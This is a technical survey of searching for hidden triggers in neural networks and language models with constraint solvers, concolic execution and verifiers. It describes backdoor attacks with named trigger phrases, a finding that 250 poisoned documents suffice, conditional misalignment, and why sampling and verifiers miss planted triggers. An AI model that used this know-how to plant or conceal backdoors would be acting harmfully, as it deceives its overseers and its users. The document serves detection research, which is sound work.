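# Constraint Solving and Concolic Execution as a Search for Hidden Triggers in Neural Networks and Language Models

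## Hidden triggers and what a complete search for them would mean

Software engineers use constraint solving and concolic execution to find the rare inputs on which a program fails. A constraint solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either produces values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Concolic execution (the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic") runs a program on an ordinary input, records the conditions that the input satisfied, and then uses a solver to find an input that violates one of them, so that the next run takes a different path. Researchers have adapted both ideas to neural networks, mostly image classifiers and small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

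A model can behave well on almost every input but harmfully or wrongly on a few. That behavior is called hidden misbehavior, and the words, tokens or pixels that switch it on are its trigger. Ordinary testing runs the model on a sample of inputs, and if the sample misses the trigger, the results look just like those of a clean model. A solver can in principle check a whole region of inputs at once, including inputs nobody thought to try.

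### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical pieces; common short words are also tokens, and the vocabulary includes single characters so that any text can be spelled out. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, 50,272 for OPT, about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 and 201,088 for gpt-oss.

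The model looks up a vector of numbers for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that let each position draw on the others. At the end it computes one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. So the whole model is a function, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write as

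$$\mathcal{M}: V^C \longrightarrow \Delta(V),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $C$ the number of tokens the model can take in and $\Delta(V)$ the set of probability distributions over the next token. To write an answer, the surrounding software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The function contains no randomness. Chance comes in only when the software draws a token, and if it always takes the highest-scoring one (argmax, or greedy, decoding), the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

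### Planted and unplanned conditions

A backdoor is hidden misbehavior that someone planted on purpose, together with its trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a language model (with 360 million parameters in most experiments) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and teach the model to agree with whatever the user suggested. The trained model answers about 88% of ordinary test prompts correctly, like a model without the backdoor, but agrees with the user's mistake on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase.

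A small number of poisoned documents can plant a hidden trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make all of them produce gibberish after a trigger string. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

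Hidden misbehavior can also arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. Asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model gave no misaligned answers in 100 tries. With "in the maritime industry" added, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and a remark about being bored on a fishing trip led to misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. They also trained models on a mixture closer to what a real training run might contain, insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. These models passed the standard questions, with misalignment below 0.4% for GPT-4o. But when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture and a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%.

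The conditions in these examples differ in kind, which matters for any search. "Quartz ledger:" is a fixed token sequence. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also used fixed sequences in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, where they planted triggers of three unrelated words in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One such trigger, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", was meant to switch the output to French. A trigger of this kind can be quite exact. When Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking strings on their fine-tuned models, the strings mostly had no effect.

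A semantic condition is much broader. It may be a topic, a tone, or a date after which the model changes its behavior. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to quote Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter; merely mentioning the books does not trigger it. Another of their backdoors activates only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Countless prompts satisfy such a condition, and they need not share a single word. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a duck-themed trigger gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with the training phrase and 23.8% of the time with a variation, "it quacks like a duck".

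An input-specific perturbation works on one input and usually not on others. The standard example is a photograph that a classifier labels correctly until someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. The change exploits a weakness near that photograph, not a trigger shared across inputs.

### Two search problems

Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for a set of inputs and $\mathrm{bad}$ for a test that returns yes or no on the model's output. The plainer of the two searches asks whether any input in the set makes the model misbehave:

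$$\exists\, x \in X:\ \mathrm{bad}(f(x)).$$

The other asks for a universal trigger, one piece of input that works on many different inputs. With $T$ for the set of candidate triggers, $D$ for a distribution of ordinary prompts and $x+t$ for the prompt with the trigger attached, the question is whether

$$\exists\, t \in T:\ \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{bad}(f(x+t))\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The number $\delta$ defines "most prompts", so it must be specified. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, introduced universal triggers for text by searching for tokens that minimize the model's average loss toward a chosen wrong answer. Their best-known trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a small sentiment classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed before positive film reviews. It is therefore a universal trigger at $\delta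 = 0.3$ but not at $\delta = 0.1$. Nobody had planted it, so finding a universal trigger doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, though a planted trigger that works on most prompts is always a universal trigger.

A universal trigger is harder both to confirm and to rule out. One run of the model confirms a bad $x$, while confirming a $t$ takes runs on many prompts. To rule out a bad $x$, a prover has to show that every input in $X$ is harmless, but to rule out a universal trigger it has to show that every $t$ fails on enough prompts, which may differ from one $t$ to the next. If more than a fraction $\delta$ of the prompts have no working $t$ at all, then no universal trigger exists, and a prover can show this by handling each of those prompts separately. This shortcut fails on a brittle model, where almost every prompt has some $t$ that works on it. One-prompt searches then keep succeeding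 without showing whether any single $t$ works on enough prompts. A solver has to consider many prompts jointly, by reasoning about many copies of the network that share the same unknown trigger.

Neither question has an answer until someone fixes the region, $X$ or $T$. A proof that no three-token prefix is harmful would not rule out the nine-token Latin trigger described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which developers planted in their 8-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, during training. Nor would it rule out the attack in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that spreads several keys over different parts of the prompt and needs all of them at once. A trigger can also lie outside the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model sets off the behavior. Semantic conditions are the hardest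 to specify, because no one has a formula for "obsessive about Harry Potter" that a solver could take as a constraint. The best available substitute is a list or a distribution of sample prompts, and any result then holds only for those.

The definition of $\mathrm{bad}$ is also a choice. Nazeri and colleagues let a list of forbidden tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator decide what counts as bad. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every guarantee is relative to the chosen test. For a language model, the definition also has to account for randomness in the answers. A prompt that produces misaligned answers 8.7% of the time fails a test that allows at most 1%, but it may well pass a test that checks only the greedy answer.

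### What a search can establish

The terms for judging a search come from program verification. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have throughout the region. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output violates the property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which $f(x)=x$, the region is $|x-1| \le 0.1$, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample because it lies in the region and its output is less than 1.

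A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always arrives at a proof or a counterexample. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, where every task has a time limit and even a complete verifier can run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150.

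Anyone can check a reported trigger by running the model on it. The competition relies on this when two tools give conflicting results, and requires the one that reports a violation to produce an input that causes it. Rounding errors still complicate the check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the region.

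Sampling can never show that a region contains no trigger. A verifier can report this, but the report is far harder to check than a trigger it finds. The 2025 competition therefore included networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard gradient-based attacks have difficulty finding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that a verifier that declares one of these networks safe probably has a bug. Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because it usually assumes exact arithmetic, while real computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents a network whose malicious behavior appears only in a particular deployment environment.

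Other methods conclude that misbehavior has at most a certain probability. This needs a distribution, and there are two to choose from: *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) separates the distribution of prompts from the distribution of answers to one prompt, and notes that for some prompts a harmful answer turns up only after 10,000 or more samples. If $n$ independent samples contain no failure, the classical Clopper-Pearson formula, which Nazeri and colleagues use, gives an upper bound of

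$$1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$$

at confidence $1-\alpha$. For 10,000 clean samples and 99% confidence the bound is about 0.05%. Not every small number in this literature is a bound. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study transformers of one to four layers and events with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Their methods give estimates, and some earlier estimators return exactly zero for events that do occur.

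Even a valid probability bound is weak protection against an attacker, who knows the trigger and needs only one input to activate it. Suppose the trigger is one particular three-token prefix and the tester draws prefixes at random from a 50,000-token vocabulary. The chance of hitting it is $8 \times 10^{-15}$ per draw, so 10,000 clean samples are expected even from a backdoored model. Lowering the bound below that chance would take about $6.6 \times 10^{14}$ samples, five times as many as there are three-token prefixes.

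### Counting the candidates

Enumeration, which means trying every candidate, is sound and complete when the set of candidates is finite, the test is definite and decoding is greedy. It also checks the model as it actually runs, including rounding. The table assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10,000 model evaluations a second.

| Trigger length | Candidates | One prompt each | 100 prompts each |
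|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | about 3 days | about 290 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | about 400 years | about 40,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10^18 | about 20 million years | about 2 billion years |

The last column gives the time needed to search for a universal trigger by testing each candidate on 100 prompts. Larger vocabularies make the search longer. With the 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss, the three-token search on a single prompt takes about 26,000 years. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens in Khilar's model, which has a vocabulary of 49,152, so it belongs in the bottom row. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly affects whether it works, so a search can put every candidate at the front instead of trying each position. More than one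 candidate may also work, because training a model on one phrase plausibly makes close variants of it work too, as Khilar notes. That would shorten the search for a first hit but not a proof of absence, which has to account for every candidate.

Faster hardware extends an exhaustive search by at most one token, because each additional token multiplies the work by 50,000. A search for longer triggers must avoid running the model on every candidate. Gradient search over tokens does this by following the model's derivatives toward promising candidates, but it offers no guarantee about the ones it skips. Solver-based methods group inputs by their path conditions, which are the conditions the inputs meet during the computation, and try to settle each group with a single query. This keeps the guarantee, but it saves work only if there are far fewer groups than inputs and each query takes little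 compute.

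## How concolic execution finds hidden conditions in ordinary software

Suppose a program takes one 32-bit integer $x$ and misbehaves only if $7x+3=2026$. Exactly one of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs triggers the misbehavior, so a random test has about a one in four billion chance of finding it. Concolic execution finds the input with two runs and one query to a solver.

The first run can use any input, say $x=5$. While the program computes 38, the tool builds a formula for the same value, $7\alpha+3$, where $\alpha$ stands for the unknown input. Because 38 is not 2026, the program takes the harmless branch, and the tool records the constraint for that branch, $7\alpha+3\neq 2026$. The tool then negates the constraint and sends $7\alpha+3=2026$ to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a constraint solver that combines logic with arithmetic and with data types such as arrays.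 The solver returns 289, and the program misbehaves when the tool runs it on that input.

A run of a longer program passes many branches, and their constraints together form the path condition. To reach a new path, the tool picks a branch, keeps the constraints before it, negates the constraint at that branch and drops the later ones. It then solves for an input that satisfies the resulting constraints, runs the program on that input, collects the new path condition and repeats.

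*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005), which introduced this loop, demonstrates it on a program that fails if $x\neq y$ and $2x=x+10$. The tool began with the random values 269167349 and 889801541, which met the first condition but not the second. It kept the constraint $x\neq y$, negated $2x\neq x+10$, and solved for $x=10$ with $y$ unchanged, which made the program fail. Another program fails only if $x=y$ and $y=x+10$. The tool finds an input that meets the first condition, then tries to solve for both and finds no solution. After two runs, it has shown that no input makes the program fail, which random testing could not establish.

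The solver has to use the machine's arithmetic. With 2027 in place of 2026, the equation $7x+3=2027$ has no whole-number solution, so a solver that works with unbounded integers would report the branch as unreachable. But a 32-bit program reaches it at $x=-1{,}227{,}133{,}224$, because the multiplication overflows and wraps around. Tools therefore usually represent integers as strings of bits, though *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting long formulas as one reason solving is slow.

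### Symbolic execution with and without a concrete run

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) describes the older method, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete input, so that each variable holds a formula. At an IF statement, the path condition may already determine which branch to take. If it doesn't, the execution forks into two copies, one adding the tested condition to its path condition and the other adding the negation. The forks form a tree in which at least one input leads to each leaf and no input satisfies the path conditions of two leaves. King's system, EFFIGY, handled small integer programs. The tree is infinite for most programs, so EFFIGY let the user choose a branch at each fork.

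Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that in concolic execution the concrete run determines which way each branch goes, and the tool calls the solver only to leave the current path. The concrete run also supplies an actual value wherever a formula is missing. A purely symbolic tool, by contrast, needs a formula for everything the program does and must call the solver at every fork. Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) coined the word "concolic" in *CUTE* and extended the method to programs that take linked data structures as input. They credit Larson and Austin with first combining concrete and symbolic execution, in a tool that checked for violations only along the path of an input the user supplied.

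Concolic execution has the largest advantage over random testing when a failure needs several inputs in the right order. The DART paper reports a test on a toy air-conditioning controller that reads 32-bit messages and fails only if it receives a 3 and then a 0. DART found this sequence in seven runs, which took less than a second. A random pair of messages has one chance in $2^{64}$ of triggering the failure, and trying every pair at a million runs a second would take about 585,000 years.

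### Triggers in malware

Malicious programs often do nothing suspicious until a certain date or command arrives, and analysts used to look for these conditions by hand. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) automated the search with a tool called MineSweeper, which works on compiled programs without their source code. The analyst names the kinds of input that might carry a trigger, such as the system clock. MineSweeper treats values from those sources as unknowns and computes everything else normally. At each branch that depends on an unknown, it uses the solver to find which sides are possible and explores those. It then runs the malware with the solver's values in a controlled environment to show what the malware does.

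| Program | Trigger | Branches that depend on it | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | title of the active window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| Tribe Flood Network, an attack tool | network commands | 14 | 21 minutes |

For NetSky, the tool recovered an attack window of February 26, 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. For MyDoom, it found two attack dates and the date the worm stops spreading. Brumley and colleagues checked that the search had found all the known triggers in the two worms and the keylogger. This is good evidence that the method works on real code, but the sample is four programs. Checking against known triggers also can't rule out others.

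The searches were short because each trigger depended on only a few simple comparisons. At most about 0.005% of the instructions involved the unknown inputs, and the tool could execute the rest normally. In a neural network, nearly all of the arithmetic depends on the input, so the tool could execute very little of it normally.

MineSweeper also relied on an analyst to name the right kind of input. If the analyst chose wrongly, it would miss the trigger, although it could list the input sources that the malware read. On the keylogger, it was slowed by a standard function that searches for one string inside another, because the function compares characters one at a time and each comparison is a branch. Brumley and colleagues replaced the function with a short summary of its effect, and the two minutes in the table are the time with that summary. Formulas with division or remainders also slowed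 the solver considerably. If a query ran out of time, the tool abandoned that path, and the solver could fail on a condition that depended on a hash function. No tool can find every trigger in every program, because that would require solving the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

### What a finished search proves

Godefroid and colleagues state DART's guarantee as a theorem with three outcomes. If DART reports a bug, some input causes it. If DART stops without reporting one, no input causes a failure and the runs have covered every path. Otherwise, DART runs forever. In verification terms, this makes DART sound but not complete.

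Only the second outcome would rule out a trigger. It requires a finite number of feasible paths and a solver that answers every query correctly. DART reached it in six runs for the air-conditioning controller with a single message, but this is rarely possible for larger programs.

One obstacle is path explosion. Each branch can double the number of paths, so 40 independent branches give about a trillion. Branches are often not independent, though. King gives a program with two loops in which the conditions from the first loop determine the result of every test in the second, so the second never forks. In the worst case, each input has its own path, and grouping inputs by path doesn't reduce the work. This happens in a program that tests each bit of a 32-bit integer separately. Activation patterns, the neural counterpart of paths, can multiply in the same way.

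Repeated calls and loops make the number of paths grow even faster. On a 400-line implementation of an authentication protocol, DART needed 5 runs to cover every path through one call, 85 for two successive calls and 6,260 for three. A loop whose number of passes depends on the input has a separate path for each count, so the search never ends if the count has no limit. MineSweeper dealt with loops by trying one pass first and moving further passes to the end of the queue. Godefroid writes in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing all feasible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs.

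A partial search can still find many bugs. According to Baldoni and colleagues, Microsoft has run symbolic execution tools around the clock since 2008, and these tools found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of altered files) discovered during the development of Windows 7.

Operations that the solver doesn't support cause a different kind of loss. DART's solver handles only linear arithmetic, so it cannot solve a test such as $x^3>0$. DART instead uses the result from the concrete run and continues. If $x$ is positive in that run, DART can still solve a later condition such as $y=10$ and find the bug behind it, whereas a purely symbolic tool would have stopped at the cube. However, the path condition no longer includes the cube, so DART cannot deliberately choose an $x$ that takes the other branch. It then marks the search as incomplete and can no longer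 report that the program is safe.

Calls to outside code have the same effect, and Baldoni and colleagues give two examples of how they mislead a search. In the first, a program passes its input to a library function and fails if the result is positive. Without a formula for the function, the tool can't relate the result to the input, so it may never reach the failing branch. In the second, a library function replaces $x$ with its absolute value before the program tests whether $x<0$. The solver proposes $x=-1$, but the run takes the other branch, and the tool can't determine that no input would satisfy the test.

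A query can also be too hard for the solver even if the solver supports every operation in it. Luo and colleagues discuss a program that reads two decimal numbers and misbehaves if at most 20 floating-point numbers (the finite set of fractions that a computer can represent) lie between them. The program counts these numbers in a loop. For 1.00 and 1.00001, the loop runs 84 times and the path condition grows to hundreds of clauses. Finding the bug required a special version of KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, and that version took its developers more than ten months to build.

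### Language models in the loop

Recent tools use language models to get past these obstacles. *ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) keeps the solver as its main method and calls a language model to propose starting inputs, when the solver fails on a query, and when new inputs stop reaching new code. The tool runs the concrete inputs the model suggests, and ordinary concolic execution continues from the paths they follow. On three groups of Python programs, this raised line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, by 8.6, 15.1 and 17.0 percentage points. The gains were largest around library calls, text parsers and similar barriers. The language model cost $1.63 for 1,190 runs. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) divides the work by path, using a solver for numerical conditions and a language model for conditions that depend on meaning.

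In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026), Bouras and Mechtaev have a language model write helper code for the solver. In one example, a function computes the sine and cosine of $x$ and then branches on whether their product is negative. An earlier test requires $|x|\geq 2$. The solver can't handle the trigonometry, so their tool, Gordian, treats the sine and cosine as free unknowns and gets the values 10 and −1, which no angle produces. The model's helper code works backward to the closest real angle, about 1.67. An optimizer then moves this to 2.0, the nearest value that passes the earlier test. Running the original program confirms that this value reaches the branch. Across 53 small "logic bomb" programs, a mathematics library and four programs that parse structured input, Gordian covered 28.5% to 115.2% more code than conventional symbolic execution.

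Luo and colleagues go further and have a language model write the path conditions, which can be in plain English, and solve them with tools it selects. For the floating-point program, the model wrote the condition as a sentence, then wrote a short Python script and found that 1.0 and 1.000002384185791 trigger the bug. On eight C and C++ programs, their tool covered 115% to 233% more branches than four established tools did in 48 hours, and it found 11 previously unknown bugs across their benchmarks. Each input took 69 seconds and cost $0.21 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the price and speed are probably out of date.

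Bouras and Mechtaev object that a model in this role fails to combine conditions that come from distant parts of a program and must all hold at once. They report that in the sine and cosine example, Luo and colleagues' tool failed to combine the sign condition with the earlier test on $|x|$. Luo and colleagues' error analysis partly supports the objection. Of 50 failed attempts on one program, 24% came from wrong or incomplete path conditions. But in another 36%, the target branch was unreachable in the program as configured, so no method could have succeeded.

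These results measure coverage and bugs, and high coverage is weak evidence that a trigger is absent. In a small program from the survey by Baldoni and colleagues, the input $a=1$, $b=0$ executes every line without a failure, while $a=2$, $b=0$ follows the same branches and fails. ConcoLixir stops searching once every line has run. Gordian sometimes restricts a data structure to a few shapes that the model selects as relevant, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out triggers in the other shapes. Luo and colleagues state that concolic execution based on language models cannot be used for verification. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) uses a model to rank the unexplored paths and loosen conditions on which the solver fails. It loosens even conditions that the solver has proved unsatisfiable, and so discards the results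 that a proof of absence would need.

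## Treating a ReLU network as a program with paths

Neural networks usually contain no IF statements for concolic execution to explore, but many pass each neuron's value through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which behaves like a branch. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translate each ReLU into an instruction that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The ReLU is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. The activation pattern, which records which ReLUs are active for a given input, corresponds to a program path.

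Along one such path the network is linear. An active ReLU leaves its value unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so only weighted sums of weighted sums remain. Write $W_k$ and $b_k$ for the weights and biases of layer $k$, and $D_k$ for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. A network with two hidden layers then computes

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3 .$$

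The pattern fixes $D_1$ and $D_2$, so the expression reduces to $Ax+c$. Each ReLU also adds one linear inequality to the path condition, since its input must be positive if the ReLU is active and at most zero if it is not. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex region. Linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find an input in such a region or show that the region is empty. In this respect, a ReLU network is easier to analyze than ordinary software, whose path conditions may contain cubes or hash functions.

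### A network with three ReLUs

Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.9),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.9),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-0.15).$$

The output is $100h_3$, and an output above 1 is bad. At (0.5, 0.5) all three ReLUs are inactive and the output is 0. Small changes to the inputs leave it at 0, so the gradient is zero and gradient search has no direction to follow. The gradient is zero on 99.875% of the square, so a search needs about 800 random restarts on average to find a point where the gradient is nonzero.

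Concolic execution finds a bad input in six runs if it treats the test "output above 1" as one more branch.

| Run | Input | Active ReLUs | Output | Share of the square with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | none | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.95) | h2 | 0 | 9% |
| 3 | (0.95, 0.5) | h1 | 0 | 9% |
| 4 | (0.95, 0.95) | h1, h2 | 0 | 0.875% |
| 5 | (0.976, 0.976) | h1, h2, h3 | 0.2 | 0.125% |
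| 6 | (1, 1) | h1, h2, h3 | 5 | as in run 5 |

The first run satisfies $x_1\le 0.9$ and $x_2\le 0.9$. Negating the second condition gives run 2, and negating the first gives run 3. Negating $x_2\le 0.9$ in run 3 gives run 4. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ both active, the condition that keeps $h_3$ inactive is $x_1+x_2\le 1.95$, and negating it gives run 5. The output is now $100(x_1+x_2)-195$, which exceeds 1 when $x_1+x_2>1.96$. The solver returns (1, 1), for example.

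All other queries are unsatisfiable. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each at most 0.1, $h_3$ can be active only if both of them are active, so only five of the eight patterns are feasible. The output is 0 in four of those five, so the search also locates the bad inputs exactly, in a triangle in the corner that covers 0.08% of the square.

Random sampling would hit that triangle after about 1,250 draws, so this network doesn't need the solver. The solver becomes useful when there are more inputs. Suppose ten inputs each feed a ReLU like $h_1$, and an eleventh ReLU becomes active when their sum exceeds 0.95. The bad region then covers about $3\times10^{-21}$ of the input space, which is far too small for random sampling to find. Yet only 1,025 patterns are feasible, and checking each one takes a linear program with ten unknowns.

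### How many patterns are reachable

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ patterns, but many of these are infeasible. Hanin and Rolnick show that in a network with random weights, the average number of patterns depends mainly on the number of neurons $N$ and the number of inputs $d$, and hardly on depth. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, it is roughly

$$\frac{N^{d}}{d!}.$$

For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 ReLUs, this gives 4,608 patterns, compared with a theoretical maximum of $2^{96}$, or about $8\times10^{28}$. Training did not change the number of patterns much. Even when such networks were trained to memorize random labels, it stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

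The count is small only because these networks have two inputs. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns along lines and two-dimensional slices through the input space. A full MNIST image has 784 pixels, and with 10,000 ReLUs the formula gives about $10^{1200}$ patterns. If a network has fewer ReLUs than inputs, their bound is $2^N$, which excludes no patterns. The bound is also on an average, so it does not limit someone who chooses the weights to hide a trigger. A small region around one image contains far fewer patterns than the whole input space, which is one reason verifiers usually work on such regions.

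### Coverage criteria

Since nobody can test every pattern, researchers adapted coverage criteria such as line coverage from software testing. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T)=\frac{|\{n:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{\text{number of neurons}} .$$

Line coverage is nearly useless here, because the code that evaluates a network runs the same lines for almost every input. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, depends heavily on the threshold chosen. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

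Modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter criterion from aviation software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and B", the tests would be both true, only A true, and only B true. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this into four criteria for neural networks, which treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. One of the four, sign-sign coverage, requires two tests between which a condition neuron and the decision neuron both switch between active and inactive, while every other neuron in the condition layer keeps its state. In the three-ReLU network, runs 2 and 5 do this for $h_1$ and $h_3$.

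Another criterion, neuron boundary coverage, requires tests that push each neuron's value above or below set limits. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present a tool that measures six such criteria. They tried it on small vision networks such as LeNet-5 and ResNet20.

### DeepConcolic

In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) turned these criteria into goals for a solver. Their tool, DeepConcolic, takes a network, a starting image and a list of test requirements, each a logical formula such as "some input activates this neuron". It generates new tests until it has met or abandoned each requirement.

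To choose its next target, the tool runs the network on all existing tests and picks the unmet requirement and test that are closest to each other. For neuron coverage, this means finding the neuron not yet activated by any test, and the test that gives it the highest value before the ReLU. The tool first rescales the values because layers differ in magnitude. If values go down to −10 in one layer and −100 in the next, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is closer to activation than one at −1 in the first.

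The chosen test, or seed, supplies an activation pattern, which the tool modifies and translates into a linear program. With $u$ for a neuron's value before the ReLU and $v$ for its value after, the constraints are

$$u_{k,i}=\sum_j w_{k-1,j,i}\,v_{k-1,j}+b_{k,i},\qquad
\begin{cases}u_{k,i}\ge 0,\ v_{k,i}=u_{k,i} & \text{if active}\\ u_{k,i}<0,\ v_{k,i}=0 & \text{if inactive.}\end{cases}$$

To activate a neuron in layer $k$, the tool flips that neuron's state and keeps every neuron in the earlier layers as it was for the seed. It ignores all other neurons because they don't affect the target. The linear program then searches the inputs that satisfy these constraints for the one closest to the seed, measured by the largest change to any single pixel. A second engine uses global optimization for a distance that isn't linear, the number of changed pixels.

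This shortcut keeps each query manageable, but the tool can miss neurons that other inputs would activate. With (0.5, 0.5) as its only seed, it could not activate $h_3$ in the three-ReLU network, because it would keep $h_1$ and $h_2$ inactive. It would first need a test that activates both, which neuron coverage doesn't require. A failed query rules out only one combination of earlier states, so the neuron may still be reachable.

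DeepConcolic keeps a new test only if it is close enough to an image with a known label. At the end, it compares the network's label for each test with the network's label for the nearest such image. If the labels differ, the test counts as an adversarial example, an input that the network misclassifies because of a small change.

Sun and colleagues tested two image classifiers with four convolutional layers each, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Such networks have tens of thousands of ReLUs. They limited each experiment to 12 hours.

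| | Pixel change, MNIST | Pixel change, CIFAR-10 | Pixel count, MNIST | Pixel count, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage reached | 97.60% | 84.98% | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| Adversarial examples, neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Adversarial examples, sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial examples, boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

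DeepXplore reached 77.56% to 83.25% neuron coverage on the same two tasks, but finished in seconds. The comparison favors DeepConcolic because both tools started from a single image, and DeepXplore normally needs a larger set. For the two stricter criteria, DeepConcolic started from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. Sun and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage with the pixel-count distance because the optimization took too long.

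Some of the adversarial examples differ from the original by the smallest possible amount, one pixel or one brightness level out of 255. But the tool was allowed to make much larger changes, either to every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range or to as many as 100 pixels, about an eighth of an MNIST image. Testing with the stricter criterion also found fewer adversarial examples than testing with neuron coverage on both tasks, an early sign that more demanding coverage doesn't necessarily expose more faults.

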